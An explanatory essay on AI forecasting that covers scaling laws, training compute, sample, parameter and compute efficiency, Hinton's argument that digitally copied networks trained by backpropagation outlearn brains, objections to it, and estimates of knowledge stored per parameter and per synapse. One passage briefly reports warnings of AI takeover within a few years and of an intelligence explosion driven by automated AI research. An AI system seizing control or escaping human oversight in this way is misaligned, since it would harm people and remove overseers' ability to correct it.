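# Learning efficiency, scale and forecasts of AI surpassing humans

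## What do efficiency and scale mean in AI forecasts?

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people rest on claims about scale and efficiency. Scale increases when developers build larger models, train them on more text and use more computing power for the training. Claims about efficiency concern how much ability a system gets out of those inputs, and whether a human brain gets more. The comparison with people is puzzling. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, trains on vastly more text than a child ever hears, but it stores what it learns in far fewer connections than a brain has. The best models already outperform experts at some work.

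A forecaster who looks at the amount of text AI trains on might conclude that it learns badly, and that people will keep a lead until someone invents a better method. Another might conclude from the small number of connections in AI models that they learn better than brains do, and that larger models will pull far ahead. A forecaster who cares only about results can ignore both facts and extend a trend line. Forecasters disagree partly because they use "efficiency" for several quantities, which can be told apart once they are defined.

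### How a language model learns

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number, called a parameter or weight. People often compare parameters with synapses, the junctions between neurons in a brain. Text enters the network as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. As a rule of thumb, a token is three quarters of an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), 16.2 billion words of training text became 22.9 billion tokens.

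The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the process. The parameters start at random values. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the parameters to make the real text more likely. Surprisal measures how poorly the model predicted a token. It is one bit if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand. The model's loss is its average surprisal, and lower is better.

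Researchers often use natural logarithms to calculate loss, which gives a result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2.00 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens each time. This is why Pachocki (2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and why loss is also called "log-perplexity".

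Loss covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that because loss omits reinforcement learning, it leaves out at least half of what matters. He adds that scores vary with the data and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which makes it hard to compare companies.

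Gradient descent is the rule by which training changes the parameters. The gradient is a list of slopes: for each parameter, how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. Each step uses a batch of text rather than the whole collection. In a typical run by Kaplan and colleagues, each batch held 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens, and training took 250,000 steps. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

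Backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the parameters in one backward pass through the network. Finding each slope by nudging one parameter and running the network again would take 70 billion extra runs per step for a model with 70 billion parameters. Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. It calculates the slope for each connection by multiplying the signal that went through the connection by the error already calculated for the unit at its far end. Gradient descent then uses the slopes to change the parameters.

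### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a simple approximation does most of the work:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it must compute gradients for the inputs to each layer as well as for the weights. This brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

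Chinchilla, a DeepMind model described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C is about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's figure at 5.76 × 10²³, so the shortcut is an eighth too low there, partly because it leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the passage. This error hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs by a factor of ten or a thousand.

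### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall, and its practical use is to forecast the loss of an expensive run from many cheap ones. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and proposed the form that most later work starts from:

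L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to training runs.

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication from the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the original paper added to the error. The replication's own fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. These constants imply that the best use of a compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla used, rather than the 70 or so implied by the old ones. Some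 of the constants are still uncertain (the standard error on B is 1,293).

With these values, doubling the parameters removes about 21 percent of the size penalty, doubling the data removes about 22 percent of the data penalty, and neither changes E. Although the fit gives Gopher and Chinchilla similar losses, 2.00 and 1.97, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. A forecaster who has only the loss curve needs a way to translate small differences in loss into differences in ability.

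The formula also has known limits. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that it assumes the model sees each piece of text once, whereas developers often repeat data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, the harm from fitting the training examples too closely. This term grows with model size and shrinks with more data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the effects of size and data are less separate than the formula's sum of two penalties implies.

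### Three kinds of efficiency

A learner can use less of any of the three quantities in the law, and each gives "efficient" a different meaning. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Parameter efficiency is how much knowledge or ability it holds per connection. Compute efficiency is how little training compute it needs to reach a given level of performance.

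The corrected fit gives many ways to reach a loss of 2.00, and the table lists three. All three lie outside the range of the original experiments, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Best of the three on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | sample efficiency |
| 70 billion | 626 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ | compute efficiency |
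| 20 billion | 3.1 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | parameter efficiency |

All three models use the same learning rule and the same kind of data, and they predict equally well. The largest needs less than half the text of the middle one, but it has four times the parameters and uses 1.9 times the compute. The smallest has a fourteenth of the largest model's parameters but needs ten times the text. So "AI needs too much data" and "AI stores knowledge very compactly" can both be true, and neither settles whether the method of learning is good. Kaplan and colleagues had already observed that larger models reach the same performance with fewer examples.

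Under this law, the brain's many connections cannot alone explain why a child learns from so few words. Even a model of unlimited size would need about 124 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.00, more than anyone hears in a lifetime. If the data gap (the difference between the number of words a child hears and the number a language model trains on) reflects a real difference in learning, something besides size must explain it.

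Some of the gap, though, exists because text has been cheap and developers have used it freely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 (2020) was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Meta's small Llama 3 8B on 1,875, far more than the 20 that makes the best use of training compute. Meta accepted the extra training because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. *Practical Scaling Laws* calculates that when data is expensive, the cheapest plan shifts toward using less text and repeating it more. The amount of text a model was trained on is therefore a poor guide to the minimum it needed.

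Efficiency can also mean performance per unit of energy, which depends on the chips as well as the learning method. Hoffmann and colleagues note that training larger models takes more energy.

### Effective compute

Methods improve over time, so the same training compute produces better models than it used to. This rise in compute efficiency is called algorithmic progress, although many estimates of it also include gains from better data. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012.

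Effective compute combines this gain and the growth of computing power in one measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since a reference date. If a developer uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference date, the effective compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much for the same result. Forecasters find this measure convenient. For example, Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* combines spending and chip prices into "physical FLOP", then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP".

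A better method often saves a different fraction of compute in a large run than in a small one, although the multiplication assumes that the fraction is the same. An improvement is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with training compute. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of language network. The transformer was 6.3 times as compute-efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That increase came from scale rather than a new invention, so some of the efficiency growth that forecasters see from year to year may also come from scale.

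### What "learning algorithm" covers

Transformers and LSTMs both learn by gradient descent with backpropagation, so the 26-fold advantage comes from the architecture, which specifies how units connect and what they compute. The learning rule is only the procedure that changes the connections in response to experience. Writers often use "learning algorithm" for both, and for three other things.

Some efficiency gains come from the training data. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The gain came mainly from learning from the larger model's outputs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. He also suspects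 that Llama 2 would beat the much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, some of the measured gain comes from training models on the kinds of tasks people test.

Developers can also increase scale by running copies of the same network on thousands of processors. Each copy works through different text, and developers merge the resulting slopes into a single change to the parameters. People cannot merge what they learn in this way. Kaplan and colleagues found that most of the extra data in a larger run could go into bigger batches, which processors handle side by side, with very little increase in the number of steps. Using many copies lets a model take in more than any one person could, but it does not mean the model learns more from each example.

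The last is prior knowledge. Pretraining starts from random parameters, while a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. After pretraining, though, the model brings what it learned from an enormous amount of text to any new task. It can often pick up the task through in-context learning, using only the instructions and examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Whether AI looks like a slow or fast learner depends a good deal on whether it is assessed during or after pretraining, and on whether it is compared with an infant or a trained adult.

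### What counts as surpassing humans

A forecast also needs to define "surpassing humans", which can mean at least three things. AI might beat people at one task, as chess programs did decades ago. It might do most paid work at least as well and as cheaply as the people who do it now. Or it might beat people at all cognitive work, including work that nobody has thought of yet. Even for a single task, the date depends on whether AI has to beat an average person or the best living expert.

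Two common measures are meant to cover more than one task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single score for a model's general ability. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but on software engineering alone Fable led 167 to 164. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, which ties it to the quantities above. Neither measure has a value that marks the point at which AI does most paid work.

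The kind of efficiency that matters depends on what AI is predicted to do. For a single task with unlimited practice material, enough compute can mostly make up for poor sample efficiency. A job that requires knowing one firm's customers, or a machine of which only three exist, offers few examples, so a system that needs many will struggle unless its prior knowledge compensates. Work that is new to everyone has no past examples at all. A forecaster can therefore dismiss the data gap when predicting that AI will beat humans on a particular exam, but not when predicting that it will automate most jobs.

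## What is the argument that backpropagation beats the brain?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI learns better than people do. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In 1986 he and his colleagues showed in a toy example that backpropagation could learn the meanings of words. But he told the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that many people had invented the procedure.

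For fifty years Hinton assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. In spring 2023, while thinking about how analog computers might save energy, he had what he called an epiphany that digital networks trained by backpropagation might already be better than brains. He described it that October on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). By then he had left Google and was warning the public. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted in May, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

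### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the argument from Hinton's 2023 talks runs as follows:

1. Large language models know far more than any person, and they store it in far fewer connections.
2. Backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as voltages. Hinton counts the brain as hardware of this kind.
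3. Identical digital copies of a model can pool what they learn, and people cannot.
4. A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, so the brain's apparent gift for learning from little data was largely prior knowledge.

Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than us, according to the abstract for his Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023 in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). On the MIT panel, he called it "a better form of intelligence" that could not have evolved because it needs so much energy. His use of "better" therefore leaves out energy use, where he thinks the brain has the advantage.

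The numbers behind the first premise are rough. Hinton said people have about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots about 1 trillion, Fortune (2023) reported in October. At a conference in May, he said that models know a thousand times as much as a person, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. On the MIT panel, he said 10,000 times. With a hundredth of the connections, a model would hold between 100,000 and a million times as much knowledge per connection as a brain. He did not say in either talk how he had measured knowledge, and the two figures differ by a factor of ten, so they are better read as impressions than as data.

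Scaling matters so much to Hinton because of backpropagation's history. In the 1980s and early 1990s, networks trained with it learned to read handwritten amounts, and at one point they read about a tenth of North American checks, but they could not recognize ordinary objects in photographs. Hinton told Mounk that they mainly lacked data and computing power, and needed about a million times as much of each. Once developers had both, the same procedure worked very well, and no learning rule designed for analog hardware has a comparable record.

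He thinks people had been making an unfair comparison on few-example learning, by setting an MIT undergraduate, who has a lifetime of knowledge, against a network that starts with none. He said on the panel that there is "not nearly so much difference" when the student is compared with a trained language model, though some gap may remain.

The argument also has to show that more knowledge makes a system more intelligent, because a learner could store many facts and do little with them. Hinton's answer is that a system that knows thousands of times as much as a person can draw analogies between fields that no one person knows. As an example, he asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb. It answered that both involve a chain reaction, in which the energy released speeds up the release of more. Hinton said most people see nothing in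 common. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted on the same panel that models could spot such analogies, but distinguished this from invention, as finding a good move in the game of Go differs from inventing Go. He was judging the systems of 2023 and expected later ones to be capable of invention.

### Mortal computation

The argument depends on a difference between two ways of building a computer that learns. A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware. Making every chip give exactly the same result takes a good deal of energy and precision, but it lets any chip run any program. If one chip breaks, engineers can copy the model's parameters to another without loss.

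An analog computer can use much less energy than a digital one. It might represent a parameter as a conductance, which is how easily current flows through a component. A voltage applied to the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and where wires meet, their currents add. The circuit therefore multiplies and adds without the many switching transistors that a digital chip uses for the same operations.

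But no two analog components are quite alike. Suppose a unit on chip A should produce 1.00 from two connections, and training has set both to 0.50. One component passes 90 percent of its setting and the other 110 percent, so the unit produces 0.45 + 0.55, or 1.00. Chip B's components pass 120 and 105 percent, so the same settings produce 0.60 + 0.525, or 1.125. That unit's output is an eighth too high, and a large network would pass such errors through many layers.

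The settings on chip A are therefore useful only on that chip, and what it learned is lost when it fails. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, and the brain is his main example. Your synapses have adapted to your own neurons, so a list of their strengths would be useless to anyone else.

Such hardware also makes backpropagation difficult. The backward pass requires an exact description of how each unit responds to a small change in its input, and nobody has one for an analog chip. The chip therefore needs a learning rule that works without one, and Hinton published a candidate, called forward-forward, in December 2022.

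A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by teaching. The younger machine adjusts itself until its outputs resemble those of the older one. The Cambridge abstract describes this kind of education as slow and painful. DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating a larger one, shows that imitation can be quite fast between digital systems. But DistilBERT learned from the probability that the larger model gave to every possible word, while a human student hears only the word the teacher chose.

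### How copies pool what they learn

Digital copies have the same parameters in the same places, so they can share changes to the parameters directly. Suppose one parameter is 0.400 and the learning rate is 0.01. Copy A reads some text and calculates a slope of 2, so its change is −0.02. Copy B reads different text and calculates a slope of −6, so its change is +0.06. Both copies apply the average change, +0.02, and set the parameter to 0.420, so each benefits from the text the other read. With plain gradient descent, a single copy that had read both texts in one batch would have reached the same value.

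Two people cannot do this, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in another, so they have to talk. *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, estimates that the copies share trillions of bits each time they synchronize, while a sentence conveys about 100 bits. The figure for speech is reasonable. A language model with a loss of 2.00 nats has an average surprisal of 2.9 bits per token, so a twenty-word sentence, or about 27 tokens, carries about 77 bits.

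Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and its copies share only one bit about each, indicating whether to move it up or down. That is a trillion bits, as much information as 10 billion sentences. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say them all.

However, the comparison exaggerates how much information about the world the copies share. A change to the parameters cannot contain more information than the text that produced it. A typical batch of half a million tokens, at 2.9 bits each, contains 1.5 million bits. Its text would fit in roughly two megabytes, while the change to a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, a million times as much. If the aim were only to transmit information, it would be far more efficient for the copies to send each other the text.

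Sharing parameter changes saves the copies time. A copy that receives a parameter change gets the result of another copy's reading without doing any itself, whereas a person who receives a book still has to read it. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them learned, as Fortune (2023) reported. If 10,000 copies each read one batch of that size and then average their changes, the result draws on about 5 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute around the clock would take 30 years to read what the copies process in that one training step.

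### Which premises are about the learning rule?

Only the second premise compares learning rules directly. The others mostly concern advantages that a digital system could have even with a mediocre rule.

| Premise | What it mainly concerns | If the brain's rule were just as good |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge in fewer connections | Data and copying | Models would still know more in total |
| Backpropagation scales better | The learning rule | True only of the rules engineers have found |
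| Copies pool what they learn | Copying | Unchanged |
| Trained models need few examples | Prior knowledge | Unchanged |

Hinton himself attributes how much models know to copying, which weakens it as evidence for backpropagation. In his abstract for an October 2023 lecture in the University of Toronto's *Visionary Thinkers* series, he describes thousands of identical agents that look at different data and average their changes, and gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In that case the first premise is largely a result of the third, and using both to support the learning rule counts the same advantage twice. How much models know also depends on the data available. On the MIT panel, Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, a store that was already there when engineers needed it.

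So the forecast could hold even if the brain's learning rule is as good as backpropagation. A person would still have one body and one lifetime of experience, while a model could learn from thousands of streams of text at once. Copies of the model could also pool what they learn without backpropagation, by averaging the changes that any other digital learning rule produced. A 2024 newspaper interview, reposted by Today in the Markets, suggests that sharing between copies first convinced Hinton.

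The learning rule still has to be good enough. Hinton thinks that nudging one connection at a time would also work eventually, after billions of years, but a rule that slow would be impractical even with ten thousand copies. For the forecast to hold, backpropagation has to be practical at a very large scale, which it is, but it doesn't have to be better than whatever the brain uses. There is less evidence for that stronger claim.

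### Many connections, little experience

Hinton later qualified the stronger claim, saying in the interview with Mounk that brains and language models solve somewhat different problems. The biggest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, so training has to fit a great deal of knowledge into relatively few connections, and backpropagation is very good at that. A person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only about two billion seconds, so the brain has far more connections and much less experience to learn from.

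On those figures, a brain has 50,000 connections for every second of life, while Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every connection. A second of sight and sound is not equivalent to one token, but the two ratios are so far apart that the choice of unit hardly matters.

This weakens the first premise as evidence about learning rules. A learner with plenty of spare connections doesn't need to pack knowledge tightly, so low knowledge per connection might reflect an abundance of connections. That abundance could even help a learner with few experiences, because larger networks need fewer examples.

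He also conceded that the brain may have a different way of working out how to change its connections, which might allow faster learning. He expects the brain to use something like a gradient, but nobody knows how it gets one. He thinks the most important question in neuroscience is probably how closely the brain's learning resembles that of language models. Everything he says fits the narrower claim that backpropagation is better when examples are plentiful and connections are scarce, but these views are hard to reconcile with the claim that it is better in general.

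The narrower claim supports a forecast more strongly if examples stay plentiful. Hinton argues that AI can make its own. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. One network estimated how good a position was and another suggested moves. The program then played out the possible continuations, and if a promising move kept leading to defeat, training changed the network that had suggested it. Hinton thinks reasoning can do the same for language models, because a model that finds a contradiction among its beliefs has found something to correct without new data from outside. He says the method already works in closed worlds such as games, and he considers mathematics a kind of closed world. It is less obvious how a model could generate its own evidence about a rare disease or a particular company's customers.

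### Huszár's objections

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, raised two objections in May 2023. One was that having many copies of a model helps little if each copy learns little from each interaction, because the total may still be small even when the copies share what they learn.

Word order illustrates the problem. An adult who is told once that a language puts the verb at the end can apply the rule to any sentence. A network that learns only by small adjustments to its parameters may need a great many sentences to learn it. Thousands of copies can process those sentences quickly, but extra copies don't help if the language survives only in a few inscriptions. Copies that process similar text also calculate similar adjustments, so averaging a thousand of them produces one step in a more reliable direction, but of about the same size as any single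 adjustment.

A defender of Hinton can reply that some problems require a large volume of experience. Brown reports Hinton's example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 100,000. The doctor with a thousand patients will probably never see a case, and would learn little from a single one. The other doctor will have seen about a thousand cases, enough for a slow learner to find a pattern that even the fastest learner could not find without them.

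The other possible reply is that trained models do learn quickly, as the fourth premise holds. A model that reads the rule about verbs in its prompt can often apply it immediately. But in-context learning changes no parameters, so the copies have no changes to average. The model can write down what it has worked out for other copies to read, but then it is sharing knowledge through language, the same narrow channel that was supposed to limit people. Developers can instead add the lesson to later training, but that method of learning is slower. Hinton's case is weaker here than it first appears, because the method that lets models learn quickly is not the one that lets them pool what they learn by merging parameters.

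Huszár's other objection, which seems right, is that failing to find a good brain-like learning rule does not show that none exists. Hinton's abstract refers to procedures "yet found", and he told Mounk that although there are many theories of how the brain gets its gradients, none works really well. Both remarks describe the progress of research so far. The brain learns well on the kind of hardware for which engineers have found no good rule, so a good rule must exist, even if it depends on features of the brain that nobody has reproduced. Backpropagation's history is another reason for caution, because for decades it looked like a technique for reading checks. Brain-like rules may have produced disappointing results because nobody has yet run them in the right conditions at a large enough scale.

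Hinton could answer that decades of failed attempts are still some evidence, because if a simple rule of this kind scaled well, someone would probably have found signs of it. A more important reply is that the objection gives little reason to think people will stay ahead. If researchers discover the brain's rule and it turns out to be better than backpropagation, they could run it on digital computers, perhaps using a lot of energy, and the copies could still pool what they learned. Huszár's point counts against the claim that AI already has the better learning algorithm. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI to take longer to surpass people, because the discovery could speed up AI progress.

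### When Hinton expects AI to surpass people

In early May 2023, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he now predicted AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He told the *New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. The four premises give reasons to think that digital systems can overtake people, but none includes a rate of progress, so the 5-to-20-year range does not follow from them.

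He presented the argument in lectures titled "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?", including the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in February 2024 and the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025. In August 2025 he told CNN that 5 to 20 years was a reasonable bet for artificial general intelligence. He had given the same range more than two years earlier, so it now implied slightly later dates.

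Hinton sounded more urgent in autumn 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Headlines about the event focused on a warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, but that warning came from the other speaker, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026) reported that Hinton had told the BBC in October that a 10 percent risk of AI causing human extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese summary of an interview from 6 October. Both figures are hard to reconcile with confidence that AI is decades away from surpassing people, although neither is a new date for when it will.

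The reasons for the urgency have also changed. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton joined other scientists in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating pace. The one or two years he gave governments also assumed that AI would begin to help develop the next generation of AI. That forecast depends on how much of a researcher's work AI can take over, and little on whether backpropagation beats the brain. Hinton had tried handing over some of this work himself. He discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The work would once have taken about a week, though he still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant.

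## Do artificial networks hold more knowledge per connection?

Hinton's case starts from the claim that language models know far more than any person but have far fewer connections. In a *60 Minutes* interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said this suggests that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Researchers have since measured how much language models can store, and there are rough figures for human memory and for synapses. Hinton's claim seems about right for facts, but we can infer very little from it about the learning rule.

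### Knowledge per connection and per word

If a chatbot with 1 trillion connections holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person with 100 trillion, it holds 100,000 times as much per connection.

Hinton has also said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. This lower figure would reduce the ratio to tens of thousands. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, gives estimates of the number of synapses that run from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, still allowed for a wide range. But even with the figures least favorable to Hinton, the model would hold thousands of times more knowledge per connection than a person.

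Dividing knowledge by experience instead of by connections reverses the result. Suppose the model has read about 100,000 times as many words as a person has come across. If it knows a thousand times as much, it has gained only a hundredth as much knowledge per word, even though it holds 100,000 times as much per connection.

Models that share a learning rule can differ in this way too. Under the corrected Chinchilla scaling law, a small model can match a large one by training on more tokens, which makes it look better per parameter and worse per token. Hinton's ratio therefore can't show that backpropagation is better than the brain's learning rule.

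### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers usually measure a model's knowledge in bits. But a model can give correct answers that it never stored. If it has learned arithmetic, for example, it can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. To exclude such answers, experimenters train models on information that the models can't work out from anything else they have learned.

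For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the employer determined where the person worked. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date contains 16 bits of information, and a whole biography contains about 47 bits, not counting the name. Knowing a million of these people does not help in guessing the next one's birth date. The wording of the biographies kept changing, so a model had to learn the facts and not just the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li used each trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored.

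Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the study estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. But reaching this capacity took 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. After 100 exposures, models stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Compact storage therefore required many exposures to each fact, and people get relatively few.

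Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on meaningless strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so a string contains 704. If a trained model's predictions allow a string to be encoded in 200 bits, the model has memorized the other 504. As the researchers added strings to the training data, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They treat this as a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings.

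With real text, some of the saving comes from general knowledge of English. Morris and colleagues therefore used a second model as a reference, usually a larger one trained on much more text. They counted a passage as memorized only to the extent that the model under test predicted it better than the reference did. Models memorized small collections of text almost entirely. Once a collection exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and predicted new text better, perhaps because it had to rely on what the passages had in common.

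The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels in a similar experiment and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. An estimate more precise than roughly 1 to 4 bits is probably not justified.

Capacity also limits how much a model can retain per word of training text. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 390 words. A model with a trillion parameters could store about one bit for every three words of the same text. Much of the smaller model's poor result per word therefore comes from its size.

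### How much people remember

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated human memory from test scores rather than synapse counts. According to Merkle, Landauer reanalyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. They were tested minutes or days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. In many cases a comparison group took the test without having seen the material, which showed how much people could guess. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided by study time.

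The rate was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

Landauer's estimate and Allen-Zhu and Li's figure together support Hinton's guess surprisingly well. A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bits each could hold 2 trillion bits, about 2,000 times Landauer's lifetime total. It would hold 200,000 times as much per connection as a human brain.

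The human figure is the weak part. Merkle thinks it is accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The conversion into bits also requires assumptions about how memory works. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) explain in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that for pictures, Landauer imagined a random code for each image and asked how long the code would have to be to produce people's scores. This counts only what someone needs to recognize the picture, not anything else they remember about it. Landauer (1988) replied to a published critique in an article titled *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

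Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about English, nearly all of it the meanings of words. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fit in about 6 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's, but models that small write poor English. Either neural networks need a lot of space for things other than stored facts, or the estimate misses much of what a speaker knows, and probably both are true.

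### How many bits a synapse holds

A synapse's strength depends on the past activity of the two neurons it connects. If strengths are precise, two synapses with the same history should be nearly identical. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, tested this in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They used the occasional cases in which one neuron's output fibre connects twice to the same branch of another neuron, so both synapses receive the same signals.

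The researchers compared the sizes of these twins in electron microscope images. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8 percent, while the largest synapses in the tissue were 60 times the size of the smallest. That range can hold about 26 distinguishable sizes, each roughly 17 percent larger than the one before. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits.

The main comparison is based on 17 pairs from three animals and uses size as a stand-in for synaptic strength, which is reasonable because the two are closely correlated. However, individual signals are so unreliable that a synapse would have to average them over several minutes to reach this precision, yet a person can remember something after seeing it for a second.

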